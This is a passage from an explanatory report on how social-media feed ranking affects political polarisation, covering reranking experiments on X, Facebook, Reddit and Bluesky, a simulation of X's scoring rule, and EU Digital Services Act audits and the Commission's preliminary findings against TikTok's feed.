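The method is limited because the new rule works on posts that the platform has already selected for engagement, so it adds a second filter rather than replacing the platform's ranking. The extension also has no access to the platform's predictions, so it can't test a change to the reply weight. It works only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on their phones.

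The platform also continues to rank posts as before. In a trial described in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), an extension hid toxic posts from some users, but the platform's algorithm still selected as much toxic content for them as for everyone else. Their feeds were less toxic only because the extension kept hiding posts.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

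Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ordered X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method and results in detail.

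A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of political facts. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and about a third of those, or roughly one post in ten overall, were hostile.

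For the first three days of the ten-day trial, everyone kept their normal feed. For the next seven, one group's extension pushed hostile posts down the feed, where people would see them only if they scrolled long enough. Another group's extension added hostile posts at random positions, using posts from other participants' feeds that fitted the user's own politics. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

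| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the trial | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
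| Sadness, while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The warmth and emotion scales run from 0 to 100. Both intervals for the day after the trial come close to zero, so either result alone would be fragile. Together they are more convincing because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The effect on warmth lasted at least until the next day, but the study can't show whether it lasted longer.

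The effect wasn't proportional to the change in exposure. Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts changed users' feelings by about as much as increasing their number by a quarter. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they matched the user's own politics, or the true effects may differ by more than these estimates suggest, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

Participants knew that researchers might alter their feeds, which could have influenced their answers. But when asked afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. It is therefore unlikely that many people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

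The sample is a bigger limitation. The researchers accepted only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Two thirds of those who finished were Democrats. Recruitment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024, which included the shooting at Donald Trump's rally. The same ranking rule might have much less effect on someone who follows mostly sport, or in a year without an election.

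The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the result appears to contradict the 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted on the same page, offered a better explanation: changing a feed's political slant often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. The Facebook trial that demoted like-minded sources fits this explanation because it only slightly reduced the share of uncivil posts, so it barely tested the change Piccardi and colleagues made.

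In the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. A feed that ranks by engagement might therefore show more hostility mainly because it shows more politics. Smitha Milli and colleagues, however, had found that hostile posts were overrepresented even among the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed. The two studies used different definitions of hostility and recorded feeds more than a year apart.

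### Five rules on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five ranking rules on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people in the final sample. Expert judges chose three of the rules through a competition, and the organisers added the other two.

| Rule | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved divisive or toxic ones down |
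| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations of Democrats or Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709 because they include 323 people who kept the extension but didn't complete the baseline survey required for the final sample. In that count, each rule had between 1,312 and 1,444 people and the comparison group had 2,729.

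The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation that combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The index fell by 0.027 SD across all five rules, with an interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 points, about as much as it grows in two and a half years at the long-run American rate.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. The fall in the index is significant at the 5% level, but the fall in the thermometer gap is significant only at 10%. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and after a strict adjustment for that many tests, the fall in the index would not be significant. In the study's favour, the estimates for all five rules point in the same direction.

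A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people became friendlier to their opponents. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, and neither change was significant on its own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the 2.11 in Piccardi's trial, which is risky because the 2.11 covers only warmth towards the other party.

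The study lasted six months, but participants had the new feeds for a shorter time before researchers measured their attitudes. Two of the rules started on 6 September and the other three in early October, with later dates for Facebook. By the last survey, in January, participants had spent roughly three to four months with the new rules. The average also includes an earlier survey from the week before the election, when some participants had had the new rules for only about a month.

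Two rules had significant effects individually. "Add News" reduced the index by 0.044 SD and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" by 0.042 SD. The other three rules reduced it by between 0.011 and 0.020 SD. The differences between rules are too small for this study to separate from chance, so the results don't show that only the first two work.

The study also doesn't show how much each platform contributed. Among people who hadn't used X before the changes began, the fall was 0.015 SD and not significant, so the study doesn't establish an effect on Facebook or Reddit. It doesn't rule one out either, because that group was only about half of the sample.

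Several outcomes that might matter more than feeling-thermometer ratings didn't change significantly, including support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve people's scores on a news quiz. General trust in other people, a preregistered secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

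Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a rule for everyone. The rule would also apply on phones, people who felt less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might change what they write to suit the new ranking. These predictions are reasonable, but the trial didn't test them. Creators could also learn to make divisive posts sound compassionate, just as Facebook users learnt to raise posts in the ranking with one-character comments.

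Running such a trial is expensive, and recruitment for this one cost over $400,000. More than 250,000 people took the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers think clearer information about payments would have kept more people in the study, since many participants emailed to ask when they would be paid.

### What happens to use and user experience

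Platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, so they are unlikely to adopt a rule that reduces that time. In the trial that ProMarket describes, hiding toxic posts reduced daily time on Facebook by about 9%, and users also saw and clicked on fewer advertisements.

The Challenge's results varied by platform and rule. In this table, † marks results significant at the 5% level. The experience index combines four questions, including whether people had learnt something useful and whether they had seen content they considered bad for the world.

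| Rule | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
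| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues report that, averaged across all five rules, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X. Their supplement gives almost the same figures for the two Uprank Bridging rules alone. A simple average of all five rules would be −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X, so the published averages may describe only those two rules. The directions are the same either way, but the gain on X could be less than half as large as reported.

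The reported changes are small in minutes because participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in their browsers, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. As a proportion, they amount to about 11% of the time on X and on Reddit and 7% of the time on Facebook, where the fall is large enough for a company to notice.

In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers admit that they don't know why X differed from the other two platforms. They argue that a platform's existing feed isn't always the best one for its business, so a change could help both users and the company. The results for X support that argument, but those for Facebook don't.

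The two versions of the Piccardi study also differ on engagement. The preprint reports no significant change in time, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Likes also fell in the preprint, though not significantly, from 4.96% to 4.15% of posts. A less hostile feed therefore seems likely to reduce engagement slightly.

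People's reported experience in the Challenge worsened by 0.038 SD on average, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in experience. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that users may have valued, and news can be depressing. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation about as much as Add News without a significant effect on experience, so it is the more promising of the two for a platform to try.

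In the eight-week Bluesky trial, one group had a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to accounts that post constantly. After the election, this group enjoyed Bluesky more than the group with the engagement-based feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Bluesky's users lean left, and the result might be different on a platform where supporters of the two parties interact more often.

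### Ranking for approval across political divides

"Bridging" has two meanings. The two Uprank Bridging rules reward a constructive style of writing. Another approach, often called bridging-based ranking, rewards posts that people on both sides approve of, whatever their style. X uses this approach in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts and shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

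Suppose both sides rate three posts from 1 to 5.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republicans | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Attack on Democrats | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Report on a flood rescue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The three posts tie when ranked by average score. Ranking by the lower score puts the flood report first, because one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other's dislike. Authors who want a large audience then have a reason to write something that opponents can accept.

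Diverse Approval used this lower score and required at least 3 from each side. But the ratings were a language model's estimates of what an average Democrat and an average Republican would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The team that built the rule didn't systematically check those estimates against real people's ratings. The replacement posts came from a fixed list of sources, including news outlets, civil society groups and politicians, so the trial changed who appeared in the feed as well as how posts qualified.

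Of the five rules, this one had the smallest effect on polarisation, and it reduced time on X by half a minute a day. That is disappointing for an idea with so much theoretical support, though a system based on real users' approval might do better. In an article for Nieman Lab, Luke Thorburn, who helped build Diverse Approval, and Aviv Ovadya say nobody yet knows how far bridging conflicts with engagement. They add that platforms tend to cancel such experiments before any long-term benefits can appear.

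### Whether reducing polarisation is a political choice

A company that ranks posts to make people less hostile is trying to influence how they feel about politics. Critics can object that no company should do this, even for a good cause. A rule that demotes moral outrage could bury an angry post about police violence or corruption, and movements for change often depend on anger, which people content with the way things are need less.

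Stray and colleagues accept that their work raises serious ethical and political questions. They respond that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it or force people to agree. They therefore chose existing measures of hostility, empathy and support for violence, and a feed doesn't score better on any of their main outcomes for moving people left or right.

That answers the charge of promoting one party's views, but it leaves open who should decide which anger is destructive. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, excluded strongly partisan posts and very pessimistic ones from the material it added. Someone who believes the country is in serious trouble would find that far from neutral.

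Chenyan Jia, who worked on the Piccardi study, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship, so it removed nothing from people's feeds. Demoting a post is milder than removing it, but the effect is the same if nobody scrolls far enough to see it.

Existing feeds aren't neutral either, since Facebook chose to give a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like. But a company can defend ranking by engagement as a reflection of what users do, while a depolarising rule is designed to change their feelings. Letting people choose the rule would weaken the objection. Several members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, which would let users of Bluesky and related apps pick or create such feeds.

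An auditor can check whether a rule affects the two sides equally. The Challenge reduced polarisation by about 0.03 SD among both Democrats and non-Democrats. But user experience declined mainly among Democrats, and news quiz scores fell by 0.15 SD among non-Democrats. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. A platform considering such a rule should still measure them again, because a rule that left one side less informed would be hard to defend as impartial.

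### Simulating a change to X's scoring rule

Outsiders can't change X's scoring rule, so some researchers simulate it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system X published in 2023 and adjusted their simulation to match real posts from the 2024 US election. They studied the spread of links to low-credibility websites, so their results concern misinformation, not polarisation.

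Li and Gao's argument starts from the fact that X adds up its predictions, so many likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes (reposts with the user's own comment) as more thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies were 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% with high-credibility ones. Letting quick reactions stand in for thoughtful ones would therefore favour the low-credibility posts.

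In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Adding a "gate", which lowers a post's score unless the predicted chance of thoughtful responses reaches a threshold, reduced the advantage more. The example below uses X's 2023 weights and an invented gate that halves the score of any post with less than a 1% predicted chance of a reply.

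| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Predicted chance of a repost | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.254 | 0.207 |
| Score if the reply weight rises from 13.5 to 20 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| Score with the 2023 weights and the gate | 0.127 | 0.207 |

Both changes put post B first, but the higher reply weight does so only narrowly. With that weight, post A would regain the lead if its predicted chance of a like rose from 20% to just over 21%. With the gate, that chance would have to rise above 52%.

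Li and Gao report that the gate moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing total engagement or the exposure of mainstream sources. The finding held in 46 variations of the simulation, and also when they replaced the 2023 ranking model with the newer type that X adopted in 2026.

But the gate could make political hostility worse, because it favours posts that draw replies, even when those replies are insults. In the post on X that 404 Media reported, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. If he is right, requiring predicted replies would let much of it through. He also said that raising the reply weight for friends' posts had greatly reduced ragebait, which suggests that weights may matter more for hostility than they did for misinformation in the simulation.

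A simulation can change one part of a ranking system while keeping everything else the same, which outsiders can't do on a live platform. It shows what a scoring rule would do if users behaved as the model assumes. Li and Gao's use of real posts makes those assumptions more credible, but their simulation can't measure feelings about the other party because its users have none.

More abstract models need even more caution. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulated 500 users who shift their opinions towards posts they roughly agree with and ignore all others. When the recommender favoured posts close to a user's own opinion, the network split into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. This shows one way that polarisation could develop. But the model omits the effect that Piccardi and colleagues measured on X, in which people become more hostile after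 reading an insult.

X could test Li and Gao's gate by turning it on for a random group of users and asking them to rate both parties before and after. Outsiders might be able to run a rough version of the test with a browser extension. They would need to run X's published ranking model on each volunteer's history to estimate the chance of a reply, and the results would depend on how closely that model matched the one X was using.

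## Judging official audits and risk assessments

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and to pay an independent firm to check whether they comply with the law. The risk assessments and audit reports are public, with some passages removed, and contain details that outsiders can't get elsewhere. However, a favourable audit opinion often means less than it appears to.

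### From risk assessment to fine

The DSA sets out a chain of duties.

1. Under Article 34, the platform assesses each year how its service could contribute to "systemic risks". It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes measures against the risks. They must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. Under Article 37, it hires an outside firm to audit its compliance at least once a year. For each obligation, the firm gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the firm must also recommend changes.
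4. The platform publishes the audit and a reply explaining what it will do about the recommendations.
5. The European Commission can investigate at any stage and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It reaches its own legal conclusions, whatever the auditor found.

Article 34 lists risks to civic discourse and elections, along with illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, public health and the protection of minors. According to *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm ECIJA, the EU's board of national regulators included democratic manipulation in its first overview of recurring risks, published in November 2025.

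Article 34(2)(a) requires platforms to consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences each listed risk. If the weight a platform gave to replies favoured political insults, its risk assessment should therefore discuss that under civic discourse.

### How the first auditors checked recommender systems

The first audits, of 19 platforms and search engines, came out at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of them. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute compared how auditors had checked the rules on recommender systems. The auditors had no shared definition of a "main parameter" and relied on whatever definition, if any, each company supplied.

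Their methods also varied. This table shows how they checked the options that let users change their recommendations.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported | What the public still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | A desk review of Facebook's description of the system and a sample of changes | Whether the feed changed when users chose another option |
| Pinterest | EY | A check of documents and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters | Whether users saw different posts |
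| YouTube | EY | A comparison of recommendations before and after changing the options | How much the recommendations changed |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence to tell whether the options worked throughout the audit period | Whether they worked for all, some or none of it |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned tests that didn't go ahead because the audit lacked the resources | Whether the options worked |

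EY audited both Facebook and YouTube, so a difference between firms doesn't explain why one audit was a desk review and the other tested the output. Chapman considered the YouTube check the most robust. But Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) that EY gave no measure of how strongly users' choices affected the recommendations. Without one, a setting that replaced only one video in fifty might have passed.

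Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube's auditor gave positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. A negative opinion may therefore come from a more candid auditor, so audit opinions are a poor basis for ranking platforms.

Facebook's option without profiling shows what a desk review can miss. EY found that the option was easy to reach and that users could select their preferred option "at any time". Campaigners had already complained that the choice didn't last, as Holznagel (2025) notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a review for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. EY didn't mention the problem, which a Dutch court later ordered Meta to fix. Anyone with a phone could have found the fault in a few minutes by selecting the option, then closing and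 reopening the app.

The auditors did even less to examine whether feeds create risks for society. EY inspected the scoring criteria in YouTube's risk assessment and the company's reasons for each score, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had judged the risks itself. EY also states in its report that it gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Readers can therefore infer from a positive opinion on Article 34 that the company followed a procedure, but not that anyone outside the company studied how its ranking affects politics.

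*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI, which audited X, was the only firm to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender system. It also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safeguard and hadn't considered whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

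### What changed in the second round

Platforms published the second round of audits in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions on individual obligations:

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors no longer gave any negative opinions on the recommender rules, Articles 27 and 38. KPMG still thinks platforms are not open enough about how they weight the parameters, which is what an auditor of the stated objective most needs to know. KPMG sells these audits, so it has some interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

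The percentages in each round add up to 100, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This can make the results look better than they are. Suppose an auditor looks at 100 obligations and gives 64 positive opinions, 12 with comments and 4 negative ones, but can't decide on the other 20. The share of positive opinions is then 80% of the 80 opinions given, but only 64% of all 100 obligations. The second round also added four platforms that had no audit in the first, which may have shifted the averages.

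The overall opinion on each platform is a poor guide too. In the second round, 19 of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion, although few of the opinions on individual obligations were negative. X received a negative overall opinion despite having no negative opinion on any obligation, because the Commission was investigating it on so many points. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

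X's individual results improved partly because it changed auditors. It rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. The second report did not include FTI's negative opinions, although there was no evidence that X had fixed the problems. Of the 19 companies whose services had two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

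The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the two sets of risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* reports "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms describe and address threats to civic discourse and elections. KPMG, by contrast, concluded that the platforms' risk frameworks had matured. Both could be right, since a company can improve its procedures for assessing risk without changing what it reports about elections.

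The third round of audits covers 2025–26 and has a wider scope. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors must now check signatories' commitments under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The new rules on researchers' access to data will also affect the auditors' work. Neither change gives auditors a common test for recommender systems.

### The dispute over standards and independence

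Critics object most to platforms writing the benchmarks for their own audits. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY let Meta define ambiguous terms. Facebook, for example, defined "timely" handling of certain complaints as 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met that deadline, but not whether 72 hours was soon enough.

The auditors have some support in the EU's audit rules, which require platforms to supply their benchmarks and auditors to use that information when setting their criteria. Holznagel argues that auditors can use the benchmarks only to decide how to measure compliance, not to decide what the law means. His reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could pass by choosing an easy definition of what the law requires.

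Solarova and colleagues warn, however, that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes to their algorithms. Chapman thought some variety in methods was to be expected at first and could show which ones work. That was a reasonable defence of the first round of audits, but it weakens each year that auditors keep using different methods.

Another complaint is that the reports contain very little data. Chapman found almost no discussion of platforms' own metrics, user surveys or tests of how easily people find the controls. Companies can remove confidential material before publication, so the auditors may have done more than the public can see, but readers can't give them credit for unpublished evidence.

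The firms also defend their refusal to judge obligations that the Commission is investigating. EY argued that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group, the European Contact Group, advises auditors to withhold their conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows them to skip an obligation, and FTI showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion on X while the Commission was still investigating. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the issue.

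X gave similar reasons for rejecting FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically. But a company that can replace a critical firm with a more cautious one has considerable power over its auditor, and other audit firms will have noticed. This is close to the "audit-washing" that Meßmer and Degeling warned about before the first reports appeared.

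Solarova and colleagues mention alternatives such as compulsory rotation and publicly funded audit bodies. Rotation alone wouldn't have prevented X's switch. An auditor chosen by a regulator would have less reason to please the platform, even if the platform still paid for the audit.

### Adding tests of how the feed behaves

The accounting firms follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks other than financial audits. It lets them inspect documents, watch procedures, interview staff, get confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures. These methods suit a payroll system, which will probably work the same way from one day to the next, but a ranking model keeps learning from users, so a control that works when tested may have little effect three months later.

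A platform's own explanations can also be unreliable. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok said it showed 34% of videos because the user had commented on similar ones, although the accounts in the study had never commented on anything. An auditor who only compared TikTok's explanations with its documentation could have missed this.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add behavioural tests that use artificial accounts, like those in the academic audits of TikTok. The auditor starts with a question, designs user profiles and actions to answer it, runs the accounts for weeks and measures what the platform shows them. Traditional audits would still cover matters such as staffing, security and complaints, which artificial accounts can't check.

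Their worked example concerns the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. One set of accounts would have stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, and both sets would have the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would count the advertisements related to each account's interests. If the minors' accounts didn't get significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults', the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

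The last step, which compares minors' advertisements with adults', needs changing. With only a few accounts, a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance, and the platform would be wrongly accused. The platform could also wrongly pass if 20% of minors' advertisements and 50% of adults' matched their interests, even though the law bans such profiling of minors altogether. A better test would specify in advance how many matching advertisements to expect by chance.

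The approach suits the feed option without profiling. Researchers could train 20 accounts on left-wing videos and 20 on right-wing ones, then turn off profiling for all of them. If the platform ignores their histories, both groups should get about the same mix. If left-wing videos made up 30% of recommendations in the first group and 12% in the second, with a margin of error of 6 points on the difference, the 18-point gap would show that the accounts' histories still mattered. With the same margin, a gap of 1 point would let the researchers rule out a true difference above about 7 points. Checking only that the option exists would give the same result in both cases.

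Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding, artificial users are still crude, and other researchers often can't replicate the results. Branislav Pecher, one of the team, led an audit of TikTok with artificial accounts, so they are recommending a method they use themselves. Even so, an auditor hired by a platform could do more with such accounts than outsiders can, because it could compare what the accounts were shown with the platform's internal records.

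### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. They concern repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, and the harm this may do to mental health, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The findings don't cover political content or polarisation.

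Under Article 34, the Commission accused TikTok of not properly assessing how its recommendations could draw people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos. Under Article 35, it said TikTok's safeguards didn't work. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials found TikTok's attempts to vary the feed ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission said this was because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's request to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

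Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in how such systems are designed. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the case was about repetition. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That makes the investigation closer to a behavioural test than to the accounting firms' reviews. But the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests. TikTok can examine the evidence in the case file.

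TikTok's published risk assessment supports part of the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 assessment, in which TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of permitted content can harm well-being and describes models that break up runs of similar videos. But TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. It gives one risk rating to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, so readers can't tell how it rated rabbit holes. TikTok lowers the rating from "medium-high" before safeguards to "medium" after them, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Those removals are not evidence that the models work, because the models deal with videos that break no rules.

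TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how well the changes worked. Withholding such changes from some users also raises an ethical problem. A 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 had been in the group, and US senators have demanded answers from the company.

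TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works, as Chan reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. That reply doesn't address the claim that "not interested" soon stops working, but TikTok still has the right to respond in full.

The findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, as IT-Online notes. A settlement is also possible. The Commission closed an earlier part of the same case, on advertising, when TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025, according to the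 law firm Slaughter and May.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. These changes would alter the feed's objective as well as its safeguards. They might not make the feed less divisive, because a platform could drop viewing time and still reward replies to political insults.

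There is no comparable finding on polarisation. Officials described the TikTok case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system. The Commission has been investigating X's handling of systemic risks since December 2023 but had reached no decision on that part of the case two years later.

The Commission would have extra difficulty proving that a platform increased polarisation, because experiments have found only small effects on how people feel about the other party. It could more easily show that the platform had failed to assess the risk to civic discourse. That failure would breach Article 34 even if nobody had proved that the feed divided people, so finding a breach would not show that the feed had done so.

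### A checklist for reading an audit report

These eight checks work for official audits, academic studies and a company's own research. The last column applies them to EY's first-round check of YouTube's recommendation options, one of the better examples.

| Check | What to look for | EY on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | A specific statement that the results could have contradicted | Users' choices influence the main parameters |
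| Access obtained | Code, settings, records and live tests, or only documents and interviews | Documents, code and some recommendations |
| Baseline | What the auditor compared the feed with | Recommendations before the options changed |
| Outcome | What the auditor measured, and for which users | Whether choices had an influence, but not how much |
| Uncertainty | Sample sizes, margins of error and gaps in the evidence | No figures for the size of the effect |
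| Version and date | The period covered and any ranking changes during it | August 2023 to mid-2024, published in late 2024 |
| Who paid | Who chose the auditor, and whether the company recently replaced a critical one | Google |
| Omissions | Redactions, skipped obligations and disclaimers | Confidential details, and any opinion on the design of the algorithms |

EY's second audit of YouTube covered 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, and EY finished it on 27 August, according to Google. When the second-round reports came out in late November, even the newest evidence was about six months old.

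The disclaimers in a DSA audit are best read before the opinions, because they can exclude the question a reader wants answered. They are often near the front, under headings such as "inherent limitations". If the report has no baseline or measured outcome, its opinion is evidence only about the company's procedures. An outside auditor can then test the feed independently or send the regulator a list of what is missing.
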